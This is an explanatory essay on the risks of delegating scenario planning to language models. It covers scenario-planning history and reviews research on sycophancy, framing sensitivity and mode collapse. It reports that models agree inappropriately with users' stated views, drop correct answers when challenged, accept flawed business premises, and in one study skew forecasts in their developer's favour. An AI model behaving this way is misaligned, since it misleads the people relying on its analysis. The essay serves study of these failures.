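# Risks of delegating future-scenario generation to language models

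## What scenarios are for and how language models came to write them

Scenario planning is a method for preparing an organisation for the future without trying to predict it. Planners write a small set of contrasting scenarios, often three to five, each describing a way the present could develop, and test their plans against each one. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to the 1950s, when the French government, the RAND Corporation (an American research institute) and the US military took it up. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s. Governments now also apply it to AI. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five ways AI could develop by 2030. Officials had already used an earlier set of scenarios to stress-test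 policies across government.

Language models have entered this work quickly. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), a joint report with the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, drew on a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. Two-thirds of them already used AI in their work, and 63% of those users applied it to scenario development. The respondents came from professional networks run by the survey's organisers and a Dubai foundation, so they may be keener on new methods than the average planner. A model can draft in minutes what used to take a team weeks, but the draft may not cover as wide a range of plausible futures as people would have considered. Judging its range requires knowing what scenarios are supposed to do.

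### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a probability or an estimate to a stated event, such as the price of oil in a given year, and anyone can score it once the outcome is known. A scenario describes one plausible course of events, without claiming that it will happen, in enough detail for planners to ask how their strategy would fare. According to Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, the choice between the two depends on the system under study. Prediction suits systems that analysts understand well enough to name one likely outcome, while foresight suits those where several distinct outcomes remain possible. Likelihood also matters less in scenarios. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the examples of a crisis over Taiwan and a 9/11-style attack, both of which call for thorough planning even if officials think them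 improbable.

Pierre Wack, an economist who led Shell's scenario work for much of the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Wack (1985) observed in *Scenarios* that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will resemble today. Since the world often does stay much the same, managers learn to trust forecasts, which then fail at the turning points, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for US economic growth in 1982 was 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%.

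Since 1965, Shell had planned with a computer-driven system that projected six years ahead. Longer-range studies inside the company suggested that oil was about to shift from a buyers' market to a sellers' market, which cast doubt on the system's steady projections, and in 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios. Of the first four, one was a surprise-free continuation of existing trends, and the others varied the tax that producer governments took, the rate of economic growth, and the demand for coal and nuclear power. Wack recalled that the set covered a wide range of futures and that each scenario was internally consistent, but that top managers could not use it. The scenarios described the uncertainties without explaining what drove them.

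Wack's team studied each oil producer. They concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample capacity to spend the income from pumping them, so the countries able to meet the expected demand had little reason to do so. According to Shell's (2013) history of its scenario work, Wack presented six scenarios to top management in September 1972 as a river forking into two streams, each with three tributaries. In the A family, a supply disruption arrived around 1975, and the three variants differed in whether private enterprise, governments or nobody resolved it. In the B family, enough energy somehow remained available. The B scenarios were largely meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before. One required about ten years of low growth, and another required everything that could go well to go well. The last, which the team called "three miracles", required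 large oil finds in every province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to benefit consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity.

The embargo came in October 1973, earlier than in the A family of scenarios, and crude oil rose from about $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks. Shell's own history credits the early scenarios with billions of dollars in gains. But Wack reported that in the months after the presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. The historical study *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) proposes that Shell used scenarios not only to prepare for the future but also to answer arguments about oil from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and from the Club of Rome, a group that warned of limits to economic growth.

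Even at Shell, scenarios overlapped with forecasts. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation, write in *Living in the Futures* that Wack and his colleague Ted Newland avoided probabilities and statements about what ought to happen. But Wack described the A family as the most likely outcome, and the case against the "three miracles" relied on an estimate by Shell's exploration staff, who saw a 30% chance of finding the necessary reserves in any one oil province and a very small chance of finding them in all. Shell's scenarios differed from forecasts in how they were used. Shell asked its main operating companies to evaluate their strategies against two of the A scenarios and then check them against one from the B family, so no strategy had to rely on a single future.

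A recommendation can also look like a scenario. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) tell a detailed story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. They call it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) states that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences", so its definition excludes recommendations as well as predictions.

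### Five tests, and how a workshop tries to meet them

Planners judge scenarios by five criteria, which *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects from the field's literature. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely, and planners treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible. It is internally consistent if its parts can be true together. A story in which an oil cartel splits up while its embargo stays in force is inconsistent, because an embargo needs a coordinated cartel. A scenario is relevant if it bears on the decision at hand, so the same scenario can be relevant to one organisation and not to another. It is challenging if it departs from what the organisation conventionally expects. The fifth criterion applies to the whole set, in which the scenarios must differ in structure and not just be variations on one base case.

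That last test is limited because it compares the scenarios only with one another, not with futures that nobody wrote down. Shell's planners assumed in all four scenarios of their first set that producer governments would take more tax after a renegotiation due in 1975. They had good grounds for this, but scenarios that differ on growth, demand and fuels can still share an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, every scenario will be wrong.

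The tests also conflict with each other. In the 1980s Shell's top management largely ignored scenarios that were plausible and challenging, and one explanation is that the team had not listened to what executives were worried about. Wilkinson and Kupers also describe how the sets shrank from the six or seven scenarios of the early years. By the mid-1970s three were common, which tempted managers to pick the middle one as a best guess. From 1989 the norm was two, because people could remember and use them. The choice of futures matters a good deal when a set contains so few.

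In a typical workshop, a small group of experts lists the factors that could shape the topic and picks out the drivers, the factors whose values distinguish one future from another. Often the group takes the two drivers it considers most uncertain, gives each two values and crosses them in a two-by-two grid. The group then writes a narrative for each of the four cells and checks it against the tests. Wack tried such a grid at Shell's French company, crossing large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged oil regime, and found that it led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The grid was never central to Shell's method, although many people associate it with the company.

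A grid shows the four combinations of two drivers that can each take two values. With n such drivers, there are 2ⁿ combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues give an example with 15 pairs of countries, each pair either at war or at peace, which makes 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations. A committee could not read them all and would learn nothing from most of them, so someone has to select which ones it reads.

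People also select scenarios badly, and a fair judgement of language models has to start from that. Scenario planning is supposed to counter tunnel vision and anchoring (the pull of a first suggestion on later judgements), but Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the evidence for this as mixed. Chermack and colleagues summarise a case from NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a team from outside the leadership wrote scenarios that included commercial and international space capabilities. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced the centre's traditional assumptions.

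### How a language model produces text

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes modern AI as a prediction technology that language models have extended from numbers to text. The word "prediction" can mislead, because a language model predicts which piece of text is likely to come next, not which events are likely to happen.

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. For example, if three tokens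 have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at 2. A higher temperature therefore makes unusual continuations more likely, but because it acts on one token at a time, it can change the wording without changing the story.

Each new token depends on everything before it. When a model writes four scenarios in one reply, the fourth depends on the user's instructions and the three scenarios already written. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer and may plan the set there, but they also generate that reasoning token by token.

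Developers build such a model in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a request for scenarios with a consultant's report, a forum argument or a list of further requests, since its training text contains all of these. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The futures a planner sees therefore depend on both what people have written about and what raters liked.

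### How much planners hand over

In the lightest form of delegation, a model suggests drivers or connections between them and people do the rest. For example, Policy Horizons Canada's *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight*, a 2023 note from the Canadian government's foresight organisation, suggests asking ChatGPT how longer lifespans might intersect with AI-driven automation in Canada. The answers serve as ideas for a cross-impact analysis, which examines how factors affect each other. The model does more when it drafts the narratives. The same note proposes prompts that begin "write a story about a future in which…", so the user still chooses the future. The user then requests changes, and human experts revise the story.

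A language model can also generate the whole set of scenarios. The OECD's *Instant Scenarios*, a guide for experienced practitioners, describes how to do this in seven prompts. The user first maps the organisation, the players it deals with directly and the outside forces it cannot control, such as elections, and pastes this into the first prompt as background. In the second prompt, the user asks for the organisation's most important objectives. In the third, the user asks which changes among the direct players could disrupt those objectives, and in the fourth, for the most surprising and consequential changes in the wider world. In response to the fifth, the model combines these into four contrasting stories with catchy names. The sixth prompt is for two strategic questions per story, and the seventh is for a table of all the results. After each reply, the user corrects errors and adds whatever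 is missing.

The guide warns that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you" and recommends the results for informal internal discussion, with thorough review before any official use. Yet its prompts delegate more than the writing. By the end of the fifth prompt, the model has proposed the disruptive changes and grouped them into stories, and those two steps determine most of the range of scenarios. They also replace horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change, which the guide itself describes as crucial. The user can add to a list or drop a story, but only after seeing the model's version. A team that wants to control the selection can write its own list of changes before sending the third prompt.

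Practitioners disagreed from the start about how useful language models were for writing scenarios. Spaniol and Rowland (2023), in *AI-assisted scenario generation for strategic planning*, noted that ChatGPT could produce numerous scenarios on seemingly any topic at essentially no cost. They thought the results were useful as base material if the user knew how to elicit them, but doubted that such tools would fully replace the people who write scenarios. Finkenstadt, Eapen and colleagues (2023), in *Use GenAI to Improve Scenario Planning*, were more hopeful, and thought the technology could overcome the difficulty of considering multiple scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada expected the opposite, because ChatGPT drew on data about how the world used to work. It described ChatGPT's "cone of plausibility", the spread of futures it would present as possible, as "quite narrow and limited". These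 judgements came from practice with early tools. Policy Horizons also complained that ChatGPT's knowledge stopped in 2021. That complaint was already becoming outdated when its note appeared, as newer systems began to take in current information, but the complaint about the narrow cone does not depend on the cut-off date.

An Australian state government has since tried the approach in a pilot project, described in *Human–Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* (Picavet, Maroni and colleagues, 2025). According to *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from Queensland University of Technology, staff hours fell by 60–70% and the cost of delivering scenarios by about 60%. The team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. Picavet and colleagues found that human experts still had to validate and oversee the output.

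QUT treats the doubled number of scenarios as a gain in diversity, but a larger set is not necessarily more diverse. Eight scenarios that all assume open trade and steady AI progress cover a narrower range of futures than four that vary both. The savings are not evidence of diversity either, because a narrow set takes no more resources to produce than a wide one. Users in the World Economic Forum survey also valued AI mainly for speed. Of the benefits they reported, 39% concerned saving time and 7% concerned better quality and scope. Showing a wider range would require comparing the futures in the two sets of scenarios.

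### Three kinds of narrowing

Delegation could narrow the futures under consideration within a set of scenarios, in planners' minds, and across organisations. Within a set, a model's scenarios may cover a smaller range of plausible futures than the set planners would otherwise have used. In planners' minds, reading the set may lead people to consider fewer futures than they would have thought of unaided. This can happen even with a varied set, if readers stop looking once they have four polished stories. Across organisations, separate bodies with similar tools may arrive at similar sets. Each ministry or company may then have a respectable range of its own, but all of them may omit the same future, leaving nobody prepared for it.

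Each of these needs its own evidence. A researcher can look for the first by comparing texts, but the second requires studying people with and without the model's scenarios, and the third requires comparing organisations. Fixing one may also leave another unsolved. For example, if every department uses a prompt that yields eight varied scenarios, and all of them receive the same eight, the prompt does little for variety across government.

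Researchers suspect three causes in the models themselves. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's apparent views at the expense of accuracy, could pull a set of scenarios towards what the planners already expect. Mode collapse, the tendency to return a few typical answers although the model could produce many others, could give planners the same futures however often they ask. A training-data prior, the tendency to favour futures that the training text describes most often, could exclude those that few people have written about.

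## Writing the request: how the user's framing enters the scenarios

An assumption in the user's request can carry over into every scenario the model writes. Suppose a furniture retailer plans to open stores in Poland, and its strategy team asks a model for "scenarios for our expansion". The drafts may vary wages, rents and competitors, but the company will probably expand in all of them. Sycophancy is one possible cause, and two others look much like it but call for different remedies.

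### Instructions, wording and sycophancy

If the team asks for four futures in which the expansion succeeds and receives four successes, the model has followed the instruction. The set is narrow because the request was narrow, and the team can widen it by changing the request.

A language model is sensitive to wording if its answer changes between two requests that carry the same information. For example, a request could say that the city has a 60% chance of approving the first store, or a 40% chance of not approving it. Both versions state the same fact, and neither reveals what the team hopes for. If the second version produces gloomier scenarios, the wording alone has caused the difference.

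A model can be sycophantic only if the request gives it a view to agree with. The team might write that it feels confident about Poland, and the drafts might then turn more favourable, although the team's confidence is weak evidence of Polish demand for furniture. Agreement is not a fault in itself, since the team may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only "inappropriate agreement" as sycophancy, where a model validates a claim it should correct, qualify or resist.

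*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, which is excessive approval of what the user says or does, from perspective sycophancy, which is excessive mirroring of the user's worldview in how a model frames information. Scenario sets seem more prone to the second kind. A model could avoid flattering the user by having the Polish stores fail in two of four scenarios, yet still assume in all four that people will keep buying furniture in stores.

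### How training can reward agreement

Post-training often begins with raters reading two answers to the same message and picking the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will pick, and adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. If raters pick agreeable answers a little more often than their quality warrants, the reward model scores agreement slightly higher, and training makes the assistant more likely to agree wherever users express a view.

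A small reward bonus for agreement can make an assistant much more likely to agree. In a common form of this training, the best-scoring assistant's odds of giving one answer over another are its original odds multiplied by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward between the answers and β sets how strongly the training holds the assistant to its starting behaviour. In an invented example, raters prefer the agreeable answer 53% of the time, which a standard reward model turns into a reward difference of ln(53/47), or about 0.12. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3, and an assistant that used to agree half the time now agrees 77% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how comparison data can produce a biased reward, which then amplifies agreement.

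The best-known early evidence is in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). It reports sycophancy in five assistants, now several generations old, on four open-ended tasks, including giving feedback and defending an answer under challenge. Sharma and colleagues also analysed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs made an answer about 6% more likely to be chosen, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark of how well models hold to correct answers.

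Newer data suggest that the preference for agreement varies between collections of human comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded how agreeable the answers were in three such collections. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement arose where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in votes from an open website and −2.3 points among annotators recruited across five countries to capture diverse values. Whether preference data reward flattery seems to depend a good deal on who rates the answers and what the developers ask them to judge.

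Preference training cannot be the whole explanation either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of small open models, from base models through each stage of post-training, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Post-training did, however, make the models more likely to give way in conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped them more often than its base.

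The assumptions in a planner's first request resemble a suggestion in the prompt, so better rating data might not remove their influence. If the planner then objects to an unwelcome scenario and asks for a revision, the model may withdraw one that should have stayed in the set.

### What a request takes for granted

The retailer's request for "scenarios for our expansion" assumes that the company will be able to expand and will do so. It also makes the expansion the subject of every scenario. The model is therefore likely to choose drivers that affect new stores, such as rents, wages and local competitors. It combines these into narratives and checks them against the request. A collapse of the retailer's home market, or a shift from buying furniture to renting it, may never become a driver. Asking again does not help much, because every new draft starts from the same wording.

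A model can adopt the user's framing without flattering the user. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and robotics, distinguishes social pressure on a model from a false presupposition in the question, which the model then reasons from. *DLawBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in simulated legal consultations, where models based their advice on the client's account and interests and applied real legal knowledge to it, producing "professionally packaged error". Scenarios built on an unexamined plan could likewise be competent in their details while resting on a false premise.

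Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) ran the experiment closest to strategic planning in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. They gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet three business cases with deliberately flawed premises. In the first, a company hoped to relieve a global epidemic of loneliness but defined broad adoption of its product as 100 users in the first month. Only Claude objected to that target, while the other three recommended a course of action without questioning it. The second case required the company to move half its customers to a new product while keeping sales of the old one at 100%. Claude and Gemini rejected this outright, GPT identified the problem but worked around it, and DeepSeek accepted it. The third case called for deception, and every model except DeepSeek refused. With only one case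 per type of flaw, the experiment gives little evidence of how often models accept each type. It suggests that they catch arithmetical and ethical faults more readily than a badly chosen goal, which is the kind of fault a strategy is most likely to contain.

The background that planners paste into a prompt may also make the model more likely to agree with them. The OECD's seven-prompt method opens with a description of the organisation, and many assistants now keep profiles of their users. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly, so prompt length was not the cause. The profiles described fictional individuals, and an organisation's profile might have a different effect.

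One remedy is to leave the plan out of the first request. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), on the use of AI in dementia care, recommends asking about the ethical considerations of a measure instead of writing "We are planning to implement X; how should we proceed?" The retailer could likewise ask how the Polish economy and home furnishing habits might change by 2035, and mention the expansion only when it tests the plan against the scenarios. Without the plan, the scenarios may be less relevant to the decision, so the team still has to specify the country, period and market.

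### How current models respond to a stated view

The broadest recent test, Parikh's *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), asked 106 models released over about four years yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, ranging from a cat's name to a job offer. Each decision had two defensible options, and Parikh tested both, so any preference a model had for one option cancelled out. Telling the model "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement by 24 points on average, and raised it in 105 of the 106 models.

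When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", recent models tended to agree less than they did with a neutral question, while older ones agreed more. But the models that resisted this wording still went along with a stated decision, and nearly all models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", by 27 points on average. Parikh concludes that the resistance depends on how the sentence is constructed. A planning team that states its decision plainly would not trigger it.

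The size of any such effect depends on which neutral wording is used for comparison, and there is no single neutral wording. Models answered yes to 48% of the neutral questions in Parikh's first version, to 31% when both options were named and to 71% when the wording was "Should I go with Luna?" Relative to these baselines, "right?" lowered agreement by 7, 1 and 17 points, respectively.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares two opposite nudges instead of using a neutral question. It measures how often a model gives an answer when the prompt leans towards it and how often when the prompt leans away from it, then takes the base-10 logarithm of the first rate divided by the second. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. On moral disputes between people, six models averaged between 0.13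 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 0.52 (Mistral Large 3), or roughly 1.3 to 3.3 times as often. Scores generally rose as the user's language became more certain. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaned slightly against the user on debate questions.

Models may soften their judgements more often than they reverse them outright. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgements of an opinion with their replies to the person who held it. The models rarely or never shifted from disagreement to agreement, and more often moved to a moderate position that granted the opinion some merit. In a scenario, similar softening might turn the failure of the Polish stores into a difficult second year followed by recovery, and a planner who only counted happy endings would miss the change.

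### When wording moves a forecast or a recommendation

*CheatBench*, a set of tests for AI agents from the Center for AI Safety, includes seven forecasting questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2035. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each question without context, then with a line from a user who works in the field and expects the event, and then with a line from one who doubts it. They collected 100 replies to each version and measured how far the forecast moved as a share of how far it could have moved. For example, a forecast that starts at 60% can rise by at most 40 points or fall by at most 60.

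Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini moved their estimates 1–7% of the available room towards the believer and 22–34% towards the sceptic. In the example, a 5% shift upwards would give 62% and a 30% shift downwards would give 42%. DeepSeek moved about half the room in either direction. These figures overstate the typical effect, because Phan and colleagues chose questions on which earlier models had moved both ways. Some movement may also be reasonable, since a specialist's opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to separate reasonable movement from deference to the user. It compares the model's probability when no opinion is given, when a third party holds the opinion and when the user holds it. If the model moves further for the user than for the third party, the extra movement is harder to defend as a response to evidence.

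A detail in the request can also shift a forecast in a direction unrelated to the user's hopes. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a rival. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. Betley and colleagues attribute the bias to the models' own values and distinguish it from sycophancy. This gives planners a reason to leave out company names that the scenario does not need.

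Wording alone can also change the advice a model gives. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions in health, finance, careers and law, stating the same odds as either a chance of success or a chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed category between yes, no and uncertain in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% were reversals between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the other. In a smaller test with repeated runs, the difference between wordings clearly exceeded the variation between runs of the same wording. Restating the odds in a standard form, which is easy to do for any request that contains probabilities, cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

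*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a recent experiment in which reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to such wording. Yet GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed its category in 33.4% of Zhang and colleagues' cases. These conflicting results support the advice in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* to test the particular model and prompt with the question worded in more than one way.

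### How far the evidence reaches

None of these experiments asked a model for a set of scenarios, and there appears to be no published test that varies a planner's stated view and measures how the range of scenarios changes. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for personal advice, explains why the usual methods do not transfer easily. People seeking advice often make no claim that a researcher could mark as true or false, and the same is true of people requesting scenarios.

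A user's stated view could affect scenarios less than it affects the opinions a model expresses, because a request for four contrasting futures forces some variety, and a model can please the user in one story while contradicting them in the next. The effect could also be larger, because a long narrative involves hundreds of small choices about causes and consequences, and there are no correct answers to check them against for bias. The experiments make it likely that a stated view can bias a set of scenarios, but their percentages are not estimates of the size of that bias.

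Evidence about the readers is also mixed. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as a sampling problem, which fits scenarios well. If a model selects futures that match the planners' view, and the planners take these as a fair sample of what could happen, each new scenario raises their confidence without adding evidence. Bhalla and Gligorić cite research, including work on this mechanism, in which agreeable models made people more certain without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

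But people do not automatically accept what a model tells them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions averaged 82.7 after advice from a model, 83.4 after human advice and 78.7 after none. The differences were not statistically significant, and neither kind of advice changed behaviour when money was at stake. The data favoured "no difference" between model advice and no advice by a factor of only 2.6, so a modest effect on confidence remains possible. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) adds that users do not always trust a model more when it agrees with them more, and that the effect depends on the task and on how the model expresses agreement.

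### Telling the model to attack the plan

A model's tendency to follow instructions can also help planners. A model that readily adopts the premise of a request will also adopt a hostile one, so a team can ask it to assume that the plan rests on a mistake. But it is hard to know which assumptions to attack, because the most influential ones are often unwritten.

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes a University of Oxford method that starts with an organisation's "ghost scenario", the future its strategy already takes for granted. Planners reconstruct it from interviews, strategy papers and board minutes, and confirm it with senior managers. They then select a few of its assumptions and build scenarios in which those assumptions fail. Shell's "three miracles" scenario had a similar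 purpose.

At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews produced 15 shared assumptions, many of them about the supply of raw materials. The team began with questions such as what would happen if sales volumes fell by more than 10%, but found them too focused on the company. It then looked at the outside world and developed a scenario in which climate change damages the crops Fazer depends on and countermeasures fall short. Until then, managers had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

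Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, found that its executives mostly extrapolated current trends and expected AI to disrupt jobs moderately. Workshop groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it displaces many workers. They then mapped events that could lead to each outcome by 2040. The final set contained the future the executives already expected, called the ghost scenario, and three alternatives.

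At both companies, the language model only helped with research and turned the workshops' results into narratives, while people chose the assumptions and worked out the alternatives. Unum began one prompt with "You are an expert scenario planner looking to challenge the assumption that", added the assumption, and asked for arguments on both sides with links to sources. Its team then read the sources itself.

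Ramirez and colleagues report that AI cut the time for producing narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum, but they did not compare the range of the scenarios with that from another method. Two of the four authors work at the companies. The method also depends on what managers can recall or have written down, and selecting three or four assumptions out of 15 leaves most of them unchallenged. A model told to attack an assumption will find objections even to a sound one, so planners still have to judge whether the objections are valid.

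Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling models "Do not be sycophantic" helped some, did little for others and made a few worse. It worked least well when the user sounded most certain. A fixed procedure, illustrated with ten worked examples, was more successful. The model identified what the user was assuming, considered the answer under the opposite assumption, reasoned from general knowledge and only then decided. With this procedure, Llama 4 Scout's sycophancy score fell from 0.97 to 0.07 when the user sounded moderately sure, but Claude Haiku, which already leaned against the user, was overcorrected. The tests used yes-or-no debate questions, but a planner can apply the central step to scenarios by asking for a second set based on the opposite of the plan's main assumption.

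### Reversing the request

Planners can check their own request by reversing its slant and comparing the resulting scenarios. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) includes a similar test for forecasts, in which a model gives the probability of an event and, separately, of its negation. The two should add up to 100%. No such exact rule applies to scenarios, but if both requests contain the same facts, the plan should fare about equally well in both sets of scenarios.

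In this invented example, the retailer's team writes three descriptions of the Polish plan that give identical facts but call the expansion "promising", "proposed" or "risky". The team requests 20 scenarios for each description, each in a fresh conversation to keep them independent. A colleague who has not seen the descriptions then sorts the scenarios by whether the plan succeeds, which the team defined in advance as the stores covering their costs by 2035. The plan succeeds in 16 of the "promising" scenarios (80%), 12 of the "proposed" ones (60%) and 9 of the "risky" ones (45%). The difference between "promising" and "risky" is 80 − 45 = 35 percentage points, or log₁₀(0.80/0.45) ≈ 0.25 on Bhalla and Gligorić's scale.

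Twenty scenarios are a small sample, so two batches from the same description would also differ. The standard error of the swing is √(0.80 × 0.20/20 + 0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 14 points, and an approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 28 points, either way.

| Comparison | Difference in success rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable and unfavourable | 35 points | 7 to 63 points |
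| Favourable and neutral | 20 points | −8 to 48 points |
| Neutral and unfavourable | 15 points | −16 to 46 points |

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely but still plausible explanation for the full swing. If the adjectives had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 5% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. That figure would be closer to 9% if the team had picked the widest gap after looking at all three batches. Neither of the smaller differences is distinguishable from noise, so the team cannot tell whether praise raised the success rate, criticism lowered it or both. With 100 scenarios per description and the same percentages, the interval for the full swing would narrow to about 22 to 48 points.

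The team could not tell from even a well-measured swing which batch is right, and 60% is not the plan's probability of success. The swing would not establish sycophancy either, because the model may react to the word "risky" no matter who uses it. The team could test that by attributing the same word to an outside analyst, as in *BASIL*. A swing near zero would not prove that the range of scenarios is wide, because all three descriptions assume that the company expands.

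The failures may be more useful than the count. If the unfavourable batch contains a rent freeze that drives landlords out of the market, or a rival that buys up the suppliers, and the favourable batch contains neither, the team has found futures it would have missed with its usual wording. It can add them to the set however much the number of failures differs between the batches.

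## Drawing many scenarios from one model: why the same futures return

A planner who sends one neutral request 20 times, each in a fresh conversation, may receive only three or four different futures, repeated with new names and details. Similar repetition appears in fiction. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, wrote when given only the instruction "write a story", and half of them contained a lighthouse.

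Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes it as a failure to reproduce the variety of the training data, which is different from gaps in the data. A model could therefore have been trained on descriptions of hundreds of futures and still return only a handful. It matters to planners whether the other futures are missing from the model or merely improbable, because more draws or a better prompt can recover an improbable one.

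### The mathematics of preference training

Besides rewarding the answers that raters prefer, preference training penalises an assistant for moving too far from a reference model, usually the same model before this stage. It aims for the highest value of

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y is a possible answer, such as a complete scenario, and r(y) is its reward. The assistant gives y with probability π(y), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y). The KL divergence, Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), measures how much these probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. β sets the size of the penalty.

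If training worked perfectly, the assistant would end up with the probabilities

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rewriting the first expression in terms of π* shows why. It becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*), in which training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* gives the formula an intuitive reading, in which the reference model supplies the initial beliefs and the reward acts as evidence that updates them.

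For any two answers, Z cancels out, which leaves the rule for odds from the discussion of sycophancy:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If both answers earn the same reward, the last factor is exp(0) = 1, so their proportions don't change. Suppose a reference model writes three equally useful futures for the Polish furniture market: steady growth 50% of the time, a recession 30% and a shift from buying furniture to renting it 20%. If raters reward all three equally, the trained assistant will still write them in those proportions.

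Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters do not reward such answers equally, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They represent this by adding α·log π_ref(y) to the reward, where α is the strength of the preference for familiar text. Since exp(α·log π_ref(y)/β) is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, the formula becomes

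π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1+α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and r_true(y) is the part of the reward that reflects usefulness. Any α above zero makes the exponent larger than 1, which increases the share of whatever was already most common.

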